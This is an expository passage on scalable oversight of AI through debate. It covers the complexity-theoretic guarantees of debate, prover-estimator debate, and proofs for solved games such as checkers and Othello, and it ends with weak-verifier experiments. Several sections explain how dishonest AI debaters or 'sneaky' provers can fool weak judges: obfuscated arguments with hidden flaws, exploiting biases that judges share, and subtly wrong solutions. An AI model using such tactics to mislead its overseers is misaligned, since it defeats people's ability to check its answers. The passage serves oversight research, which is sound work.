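Complexity theorists can model such a person as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without showing how it reached them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem IP = PSPACE and the theorem behind probabilistically checkable proofs both fail when computations may consult a black box.

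Suppose an AI system can issue 2¹⁰⁰ different rulings and claims that a particular person would object to none of them. The verifier can show this person 1,000 rulings and can question the system without limit. If the claim is true, the verifier should accept it after this questioning. Now suppose the person would object to one ruling that the verifier had almost no chance of picking. The system can send the same messages as before, and the verifier will almost certainly accept the false claim.

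In the sum-check protocol, changing one value alters a polynomial almost everywhere, so a test at a random point almost always exposes the change. The person's verdicts also define a polynomial, but in general nobody can evaluate it at a random point without first collecting all 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts.

A second system with the opposite aim removes the difficulty, but only if it can find the objectionable ruling. It then identifies that ruling, and the verifier checks it with the person and rejects the claim.

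### Training methods and complexity classes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems, here called Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. According to the paper, only experiments can show where this holds.

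"AI safety via debate" estimates how far the method could reach by replacing the human with a polynomial-time program H and comparing training methods by the problems they could solve.

| Training method | Form of a "yes" answer to question q | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the judge's own answers | H(q) | P |
| Reward answers that the judge can check | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One statement and one rebuttal | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ᵖ |
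| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

A system that imitates the judge can't outdo the judge, but one that learns from the judge's approval can find answers that the judge would recognise but never have found. In the last row, the debate is the game defined by a quantified Boolean formula, with Alice as the ∃-player, Bob as the ∀-player and H evaluating the result. With optimal debaters, a suitable polynomial-time judge can therefore decide every PSPACE problem.

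AlphaZero, for example, plays Go far better than any human, so a novice can't tell whether a move it recommends is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can respond to the move, the first can respond to that, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score.

Counting primes shows how an opponent can expose a false claim. There are 18 primes up to 64. Suppose Alice says there are 19. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 11 up to 32 and 8 above. The true counts are 11 and 7, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits it again, and Bob again picks a half with a false count. After six rounds, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 63 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 63 is 7 × 9. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, while the best known counting algorithm takes about 2⁵⁰ steps.

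The debaters can settle what a physical simulation will show after 2¹⁰⁰ steps by naming midpoints and choosing halves in the same way. Irving and colleagues note that this protocol works only for deterministic simulations. Two correct runs of a random process would pass through different midpoints, so Alice has no single midpoint to state for a simulated market with random shocks.

### One line of play as evidence

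A debate transcript, like the record of one game, shows a single sequence of moves, and its value depends on the assumption that both sides chose the best moves available.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the temperature in February. The judge can treat whatever the debaters left out as irrelevant, because a debater with a stronger point would have used it. But if Bob overlooked his best argument against Alaska, that the hotels are closed, the judge may approve a bad trip, and nothing in the transcript would reveal the mistake.

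A false claim fails with high probability in an interactive proof, whoever the prover is, but in a debate it fails only if the opponent is good enough to refute it. A reader who doesn't know how strong the opponent was can conclude little from the opponent's loss.

The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal. If the question concerns an enormous image, the debaters can show small parts of it, because the judge can see that these parts are genuine. But Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Next year's inflation rate is similarly hidden from anyone debating a pension plan today. The debaters can argue about the odds, but the judge cannot look up the answer.

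### How far other oversight methods reach

The same comparison applies to other proposals for supervising a system stronger than its overseer. The table gives lower bounds on the problems for which a polynomial-time overseer could trust the system's answers, assuming training succeeds perfectly.

| Method | Reaches at least |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling: AI assistants help a person evaluate another AI system | PSPACE |
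| Amplification: a system learns to answer as a person would with the system's own help | EXPTIME |
| Market making: one system predicts a person's conclusion, another looks for arguments that would change it | EXPTIME |
| Debate with cross-examination of separate copies | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers to texts of any length | every problem a computer can decide |

The overseer has little to do in these proofs. In amplification, for example, the overseer works out what a memory cell contains by asking the system about a few neighbouring cells one step earlier. A system trained to agree with the assisted overseer at every step, back to the input, must get the whole computation right.

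This argument depends almost entirely on perfect training. Without it, the overseer can rely only on answers they can check themselves, so debate can handle only problems in NP. If PSPACE problems need more than polynomial time, as most theorists believe, no machine anyone could build will play large debates optimally. A proof that optimal debaters give true answers therefore doesn't show that real debaters will.

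There is still a case for such proofs. Programmers have more confidence in a learning algorithm if it is guaranteed to find the best strategy with unlimited data, even though no algorithm ever gets unlimited data. But the class P describes people poorly. People can solve small NP-complete puzzles, and nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. The table is therefore better evidence of how each method could extend a judge's abilities than of how far it would extend them in practice.

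### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know at each round which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this requirement caused serious trouble in experiments with human debaters and judges on physics questions.

Barnes and Christiano could fix some other problems by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater would use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Cross-examination prevents this for AI debaters by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which can't adapt its answer to what happened later. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, though both know the conclusion is false.

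In formal logic, Alice can defend a false claim F by picking an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

To defend a statement A, Alice picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both assertions are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Alice can then split each assertion in the same way. After 20 rounds, the argument consists of 1,048,576 claims, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. A judge who checks one claim at random has about a one in a million chance of finding the false one.

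Bob can truthfully say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it contains an error but can't point to it.

Factoring is a more familiar example. Alice claims that a 617-digit number has no prime factors other than itself, because there are none below X and none above X. Bob has run a fast test that proves the number composite, but he can't say which half of the claim is false without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would fool a judge for long, because Bob can explain that finding factors is known to be hard, so his failure to find one means little. They found no comparable sign that would expose the dishonest arguments in the physics problems they studied.

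This greatly reduces what debate can establish. If the debaters have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude, the judge can trust only claims in MA, the class of claims with written proofs that a verifier can test with random questions. The argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out and check in full, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many errors. They think many important decisions have no such argument. An expert's long experience may justify 90 per cent confidence, yet the expert may be unable to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can follow.

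### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by requiring a complete written record. The debaters receive instructions that take T steps to carry out, and some steps call for human judgement. One debater, Alice, follows the instructions and writes down every step. The other, Bob, reads the record and names a step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step.

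The theorem covers every task that the instructions can complete in T steps. With cross-examination, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only a little more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument fails because its flaw is in one of the written steps, and Bob can find it by checking them all. A computer can easily check a million steps, which would be unbearably tedious for a person.

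Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat them as random. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates that 75 per cent of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

This version assumes that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, for some number K. If K is 1, small errors in Alice's estimates do little harm. But if the answer depends on 10,000 judgements all coming out "yes", a shift of one in 10,000 in each can move the final probability by more than 0.5, so K is in the thousands. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below √T,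 which is 100 in this case.

A constant number of samples can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, even with K = 1. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, with no attempt to keep them small.

The method extends to plans that Alice devises herself. She supplies the plan and a step-by-step argument that it will work, and the debate proceeds as before. The plan and argument form an NP certificate in which some of the checks are human judgements. The judge does not have to read the certificate, but it must exist, and a debater must be able to write it. Doubly-efficient debate therefore does not help when the only known argument for a winning strategy is a tree of 10²⁰ lines.

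The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions are enough, and whether another form of debate could give honest debaters an efficient strategy without requiring a complete written argument.

### Betting against the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that follow a single branch, but gave Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes like this:

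1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. Together these imply a new probability for the question. Alice gains in proportion to the difference between the two figures if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses in proportion if she didn't.
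4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues with that claim and Bob's probability for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice again claims that a huge composite number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smallest factor into ten intervals and claims that each is empty. Bob knows from a fast test that a factor exists, but not where. If all intervals are equally likely to contain it, he gives each of Alice's claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. To profit from betting against these odds, Alice has to know for some interval whether 90 per cent is too high or too low. If she always bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Because she can't find the false claim either, her obfuscation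 no longer helps her.

Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument. If Alice's proof has 1,000 steps and all are right, Bob can still claim that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. His probabilities are consistent, and they imply that the proof fails. Alice knows that every step is right, but a bet on any one of them earns her only 0.001.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend too delicately on single claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most

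ρε.

For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to give each favourable study a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If Alice knows that a study is sound, she can then earn 0.25 by betting on it.

Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when Bob's false estimates finally catch up with him, Alice gains more than she has lost before. With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a ρ-stable argument earns on average at least

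1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any Bob. For any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is as small as the designers like, at the price of more work for Bob. They can therefore tell from Alice's average score whether training has succeeded.

If Alice makes ten claims per round for six rounds, there are a million possible endings, and picking branches at random would expose a single flaw about once in a million debates. But with ρ = 3, a useful training signal appears after on the order of 3⁶, or 729, debates.

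These guarantees have several limits. Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per round, and for ten claims this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that nobody can run, because it consults the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is less reassuring to someone deciding on one particular plan.

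The theorem applies only to questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have arguments that people could check in full, given enough patience. Factoring questions meet this condition, but as far as anyone knows, questions about winning positions in games do not in general. And if Alice knows only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, where every step matters, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

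The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The July 2026 version of the paper acknowledges the error, which three of its authors found and repaired. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author doesn't work on debate and had no specialist check it, raises a related difficulty. The 2025 version obtained stability from a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but a judge cannot verify that they are independent. Ten studies that reuse the same faulty data can all be wrong. The revised definition allows for errors that occur together, but it doesn't make ten such studies more reliable than one.

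In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The theorem supports her caution, because a long correct argument in which every step matters still loses the debate.

### How little the judge has to read

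Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity. Their debaters have unlimited computing power, as in the original proposal.

The protocol adds one stage to an ordinary debate. Suppose two systems have played out a game and the judge would normally calculate who won. Alice instead writes down every step of that calculation, as the values of the gates in a circuit. Bob either accepts her record or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of the gate, its value and its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates this takes

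log₂(m) + 3

bits, so for about a million gates the judge reads 23 bits.

A circuit of polynomial size can judge a debate about a PSPACE problem, so the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n for a question of n bits. Conversely, if the judge may use a fixed table of advice for each question length, any problem that a debate can settle with so few bits is in PSPACE with such advice.

The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. Each bit read has two possible values, so a judge who reads k bits can follow at most 2ᵏ paths, and the verdict can depend on fewer than 2ᵏ bits. If each of a million input bits can affect the answer, the judge must read about 20. A judge who makes random choices can save at most about three of these. It would be hard to prove that any particular NP problem needs many more, because a proof that one needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would imply that its circuits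 need at least 8n gates, and the best known lower bound is about 5n.

These 23 bits fairly measure the judge's effort only if Alice can write out the judge's procedure as a circuit. Nobody can write out a person's sense of whether a contract is fair as a list of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems. Obfuscated arguments also remain possible, because if Bob can't find the flaw in the original debate, he may lose it before Alice starts writing out the circuit.

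### Judges who share a bias

Doubly-efficient debate can handle judges who disagree at random, because it treats a split opinion as a probability, but it cannot correct an error that most judges share. The theorem takes human verdicts as the standard of truth, so the honest strategy defends whatever conclusion those verdicts support. Irving warns that systematic human bias can defeat the safety argument whether or not debate training works. His example is AI systems that do safety research under human oversight, since people tend to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

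Judges can make a similar error about financial plans. A plan might almost always gain $1 but have one chance in 100,000 of losing $1 million. If most judges dismiss such a risk as negligible, a debater who wants the plan approved can win by steering the debate to whether the risk is worth worrying about. The opponent may be defeated even if they know that the plan loses money on average.

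## Solved games and the length of their proofs

Whether either player can force a win in checkers is a mathematical fact, so a judge's bias can't change the answer. Researchers have found the answer for checkers and several other games. The hardness theorems concern boards of growing size, so they don't determine how long a proof must be for any one of these games. Some of the proofs fit in a paragraph, while the complete proof for checkers would fill many tens of terabytes.

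### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps. A player may take as many as they like, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 5 and 6 objects. Written in binary, the numbers are:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains an even number of 1s, which is enough to prove that the second player wins. The first player has to change exactly one heap, which leaves at least one column odd. The second player can then make every column even again by finding the leftmost odd column, picking a heap with a 1 in that column, and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal.

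For example, if the first player takes 4 objects from the heap of 6, the heaps are 3, 5 and 2, and only the fours column is odd. The second player takes 4 from the heap of 5, leaving 3, 1 and 2, with every column even. The first player always faces even columns and must leave at least one odd column. An empty table has only even columns, so the first player can never take the last object.

These three heaps allow only 168 positions, and a person could list them all by hand. A hundred heaps of up to a billion objects each allow about 10⁹⁰⁰ positions, but the verifier still only has to count the 1s in 30 columns. The same test finds the winning move, so the verifier doesn't need a prover.

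### Hex

Hex has a proof that is just as short but much less useful to a player. The board is a diamond of hexagonal cells with the same number along each side. Two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell. One tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left edge to the right. A full board always contains exactly one of these connections, so there are no draws, and one player must have a winning strategy.

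If the second player in Hex had a winning strategy, the first player could steal it. The first player would place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and from then on reply as the second player would, with the board reflected because the two players connect different edges. If the strategy called for the cell that the ignored stone already occupies, the first player would place a stone on any other empty cell and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win too. Both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since one of the two players must have one, it is the first player.

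The argument works for Hex boards of every size, and a verifier can follow it in a few minutes. But it doesn't give any move of the winning strategy, which nobody knows for large boards. It also doesn't extend to mid-game positions, because it relies on the symmetry of the empty board. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. Even the claim that a particular opening move wins needs a separate proof.

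*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no strategy for achieving it, as in large-board Hex. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

### Four solutions by computer

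Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports the same result for Othello. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six cells and try to line up four of their own. People have known since 1988 that the first player can force a win, but *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) produced a table that covers every position. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article, describes a nearly perfect strategy for a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes.

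| Game | Positions | What the solution covers | Stored solution | Computing | What an independent checker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | play from the start | about 10⁷ positions and a 237 GB endgame database | 1989–2007 with a five-year break, at times on over 200 processors | rebuild the database and repeat the searches that lead to it |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | play from the start | results for 1.5 × 10⁹ positions | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched, roughly 1,300 core-years | search from each stored position to the end of the game |
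| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | every position | 89.6 GB | 47 hours on one core | compare each result with the results one move later |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | play from the start, to within 0.001 big blinds a hand | 10.9 TB, including working data | 900 core-years | compute the best possible reply to the strategy |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year. The Othello figure is an estimate that assumes 3-gigahertz cores, each searching at Takizawa's rate of about 12 million positions a second per gigahertz.

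### Checkers and endgame tables

The checkers team worked from both ends of the game. A program worked backwards, finding the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. Every move leads either to a position with fewer pieces, whose result the program has already found, or to one with the same number. The database covers 39 trillion positions and stores about 154 of them in each byte.

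Working forwards, the programs had to show that each side can reach a position in the database that is at least a draw for that side. They needed to find only one good move at each of that side's turns, but had to check every reply by the opponent. Alpha-beta search, the standard method for such problems, also skips moves that can no longer affect the result. If each position offers b moves and the search looks d moves ahead, there are about bᵈ lines of play, but in the best case the method examines only about the square root of that number. Of roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, the team had to solve 19. Captures are compulsory, which also helped by quickly reducing the number of pieces to ten.

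After removing work that turned out to be unnecessary, the team had a tree of 3.3 million positions, which is only the top of the proof. The team never saved the complete tree down to the database because it would have taken many tens of terabytes. When someone follows a line of play to the edge of the stored tree, the program searches for about two more minutes until it reaches the database. If all 3.3 million positions needed such a search, checking them would have taken one computer of the time about twelve and a half years.

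The database also needs checking. Because it lists only wins, losses and draws, without the number of moves left, comparing each position with its neighbours can miss errors. Suppose the only move from position A leads to position B, and the only move from B leads back to A. If A is labelled a win and B a loss, the labels are consistent, because A has a move to a lost position and B's only move is to a won one. But the players would go back and forth forever, so the game is a draw. Checking the database therefore requires either repeating the backward computation or adding move counts, which rule out false wins because the counts can't keep falling around a loop. The computation for positions with up to eight pieces took seven years the first time, but repeating it in 2001 took only a month.

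Chess programmers build endgame tables by the same backward method. A king and a rook against a king can be arranged in fewer than 500,000 ways, counting whose move it is. Each further piece multiplies the number by about 60. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, and a single combination of seven different pieces can have as many as six trillion arrangements. Some tables list the number of moves to checkmate, and these can be checked just by comparing neighbouring positions. But chess starts with 32 pieces, and nobody has come close to connecting the starting position to the tables.

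### Trusting a long computation

Takizawa solved Othello in layers. He began with the 2.96 million positions that have 50 empty squares and selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would make the whole game a draw. To prove these predictions, he needed the results of 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, searched each one far enough to settle it.

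His perfect player looks up its moves in the stored results until 36 squares are left, then uses Edax. A user therefore relies on Edax for both the stored results and the remaining moves. Anyone can download the results and the program and repeat any part of the search, but repeating all of it would take about as much computing as the original proof.

Takizawa concedes that hardware faults may have caused errors, though nearly all the computers had error-correcting memory. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, he argues that an isolated error would almost certainly leave the final result unchanged. This is plausible because a wrong value deep in the tree usually affects a move that the player wouldn't choose, or one that another line of play makes irrelevant. But the argument covers only isolated errors, and a bug in Edax could produce the same kind of mistake in millions of positions. Running Edax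 again would reproduce those mistakes, so a separately written program would be a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues report that others had independently verified parts of the checkers computation, and that a comparison of the main lines with human analysis found errors only in the human analysis.

Neither proof guarantees a win when an opponent makes a losing mistake. The checkers proof tree may not show how to win after such a mistake, because proving that the game is a draw doesn't require it. Takizawa's player never loses, but it may draw a game it could have won.

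### A strategy and its proof as separate files

In *Semi-Strongly Solved*, Takizawa (2024) measures how much longer a proof can be than the strategy it supports. The paper defines a solution that is correct in every position that can arise when at least one player makes no mistakes, so that player can exploit every mistake the opponent makes. Takizawa computed this kind of solution for 6 × 6 Othello and counted the positions needed to play separately from those needed only to check the solution.

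| | 6 × 6 Othello | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions needed to play perfectly | 97 million | 342 million |
| Further positions needed for the proof | 42,890 million | 157 million |
| All positions that can arise | more than 4.4 million million | 4.5 million million |

In 6 × 6 Othello, the additional evidence needed to verify the strategy is 441 times as large as the strategy itself. A player needs only the best move in each position, but a verifier also needs evidence that the other moves are no better. This applies even when the player has a winning move, because Takizawa scored the game by the winning margin and another move might win by more.

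For Connect Four, Takizawa counted only wins, draws and losses. Nothing is better than a win, so once the verifier has confirmed that a move wins, it doesn't need to check the alternatives. This is one reason the additional evidence is smaller than the strategy for Connect Four. The other is that Takizawa used Böck's finished table to always try the best move first. A prover without such a table would examine more positions, so the Connect Four figures show how small a proof can be under ideal conditions.

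### How Connect Four became small enough

Böck's table packs about 50 positions into each byte by using binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions about the cells of the board. The diagram merges branches that would continue in the same way, so one path can represent millions of positions. A program can also operate on a whole set of positions at once, for example to find every position from which a player can reach a lost position.

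As with the equality formulas, much of the diagrams' size comes from the language, in this case the questions used to describe the board. The usual description has two questions for each cell, one for each player's discs, and another for whose turn it is, which makes 85. Böck used 50. His version adds one cell to each column and uses a marker to show where the discs end, so one question per cell is enough to tell the players' discs apart. The computation fit into 128 gigabytes of memory with this description but not with the usual one. A different approach by an earlier group would have taken an estimated 93 days on a larger machine.

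Every move in Connect Four adds a disc, so positions never repeat, and comparing each position's result with those one move later is enough to check the table. Böck's position counts match John Tromp's earlier ones, and the results agree with the earlier group's partial solution. The table isn't needed just to find out whether the first player wins. A search without it took 128 seconds to confirm that the first player can win with the 41st disc at the latest, and most people would need longer than that to download the table.

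A larger board would soon remove this convenience. Adding one row raises the number of possible positions from 4.5 trillion to 162 trillion. Böck's program took almost two days just to count them.

### Checking a poker strategy by its best reply

In limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, so a good strategy must sometimes bluff, choosing when at random. A table of wins and losses therefore can't describe it. Bowling and colleagues instead measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much less it earns on average against the most damaging opponent than perfect play would guarantee.

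In the penalty shoot-out described earlier, the kicker's best strategy guarantees a 70 per cent chance of a goal. If the kicker instead shoots left 40 per cent of the time, a goalkeeper who always dives left reduces that chance to 68 per cent, so the strategy's exploitability is two percentage points.

In poker the calculation is much longer but follows the same idea. Once one player's strategy is fixed, only the opponent has decisions to make. The program works backwards from the end of the hand. At each of the opponent's decisions, it considers every pair of cards the player might hold and how likely the player would have been to bet the same way with them. It then picks the action with the best average result for the opponent. The average it calculates for the start of the hand is the most that any opponent could win, on average, against the strategy.

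The check doesn't depend on how the strategy was found. Bowling and colleagues had a program play against itself and record, for each decision, how much better the other actions would have done. The program then chose the more promising actions more often. After 1,579 rounds on about 4,800 cores, it had a strategy called Cepheus. A verifier only needs to compute the best reply to Cepheus, but this computation has to account for a game with 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Such a computation was long considered infeasible, until a faster method in 2011 exploited regularities in the game. Bowling and colleagues tested their version of this method on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies.

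The best reply to Cepheus wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the basic stake. To judge whether this is small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck matters enough that, even after these 61 million hands, an opponent who always chose the best reply would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of being behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved. The same calculation proves that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

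Measuring exploitability also reveals weaknesses that don't show up in matches. The figures below compare how much some earlier programs lose to Cepheus with how much they lose to the best reply, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
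| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus, a nearly perfect player, but an opponent who knew each program's strategy could have won almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Even two million games against Cepheus would not have exposed this weakness, because Cepheus plays to avoid losses and isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

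### Winning strategies from general solvers

The checkers, Othello, Connect Four and poker teams all wrote or adapted programs for their own game. In principle, a general solver for quantified Boolean formulas could handle any game that someone can describe to it. *Positional Games and QBF* (Mayer-Eichberger and Saffidine, 2020) presents a more compact way to translate tic-tac-toe, Hex and similar games into formulas, and proposes several historically important game problems as milestones for the solvers.

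*Concise QBF Encodings for Games on a Grid (extended version)* (Shaik and van de Pol, 2023) introduces a language for describing grid games. A program translates the description into a formula that is true exactly when Black, the first player, can win within a given number of moves. The length of the formula grows only in proportion to the description and the number of moves. If the formula is true, some solvers can produce a certificate, a set of functions that compute Black's moves from White's earlier ones. Checking that this strategy always wins is a coNP question, as it is for any strategy supplied as a program, and the verifier can give it to an ordinary logic solver.

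A correct certificate proves that the formula is true, but the formula may describe the wrong game. For example, if the translation leaves out the edge of the board, a line of three discs might continue on the opposite side. Shaik and van de Pol therefore let a person play against the certificate and see the board after each move, mainly to test their translation rather than the solver. A few games can expose a mistake in the translated rules but can't prove that the translation is correct.

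So far the method works only for small boards. Shaik and van de Pol report that an earlier attempt to solve the full game of Connect Four with such formulas failed, although Böck's specialised search solves it in about two minutes. The general solvers can produce a certificate in a standard format, but not yet for most games that people play.

### Estimating proofs for unsolved games

Researchers choose games that they have some hope of solving, so the solved games don't show that most games have manageable proofs. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that every game solved before checkers either had relatively few positions or had good moves that were easy to find.

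The two largest searches give a rough estimate for chess. The forward search in checkers covered about 10¹⁴ of 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the search in Othello about 10¹⁸ of 10²⁸. In both cases, the exponent for the search is about two thirds of the exponent for the whole game. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. If the same ratio held for chess, a proof would require searching 10²⁷ to 10³³ positions. At the speed of Takizawa's Othello search, even the lower figure would take a billion cores about 900 years.

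Two games are too few to support such an estimate, and a third contradicts it. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5 × 5 board is a draw. The game's search space is about as large as that of checkers, yet the work was done mostly on ordinary laptops. The proof consists of one strategy for White and one for Black, both short enough for a person to check by hand, because most departures from the main line are quickly settled. The number of positions therefore does not determine the length of the proof, so a similarly short proof may exist for full chess. No theorem rules this out, but there is no sign of such a proof either.

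Until somebody finds a proof, players have only the evaluations of strong programs, which can be very misleading. In minichess, a version of Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, gave some positions a score of up to +6, normally a decisive advantage, although they were completely equal.

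## Experiments with weak judges and strong systems

Experiments on oversight use questions that the researchers can already answer. The researchers withhold the answers from a weak judge, let a stronger system argue for a right or wrong one, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. They need to know the answers in advance to score the judge, just as chess players know that Stockfish misjudges minichess only because somebody had already proved the result. This requirement limits the experiments to questions that somebody can settle, and most of those have fairly short evidence for the answer.

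### Training a system to write checkable solutions

The obvious certificate for a school word problem is its worked solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used such problems to test whether a large language model can learn to write solutions that a much smaller one can check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They first trained the large model only to reach the right final answer. It improved at this, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

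The researchers then trained a prover against a verifier about a thousandth of its size, over several rounds. In each round, the verifier learned from labelled examples to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the sentence it came from. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

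To test soundness, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against the smaller verifier, two of the three types of attack kept working until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are far from complete. A failed attack shows only that this particular prover didn't fool the verifier with this much training.

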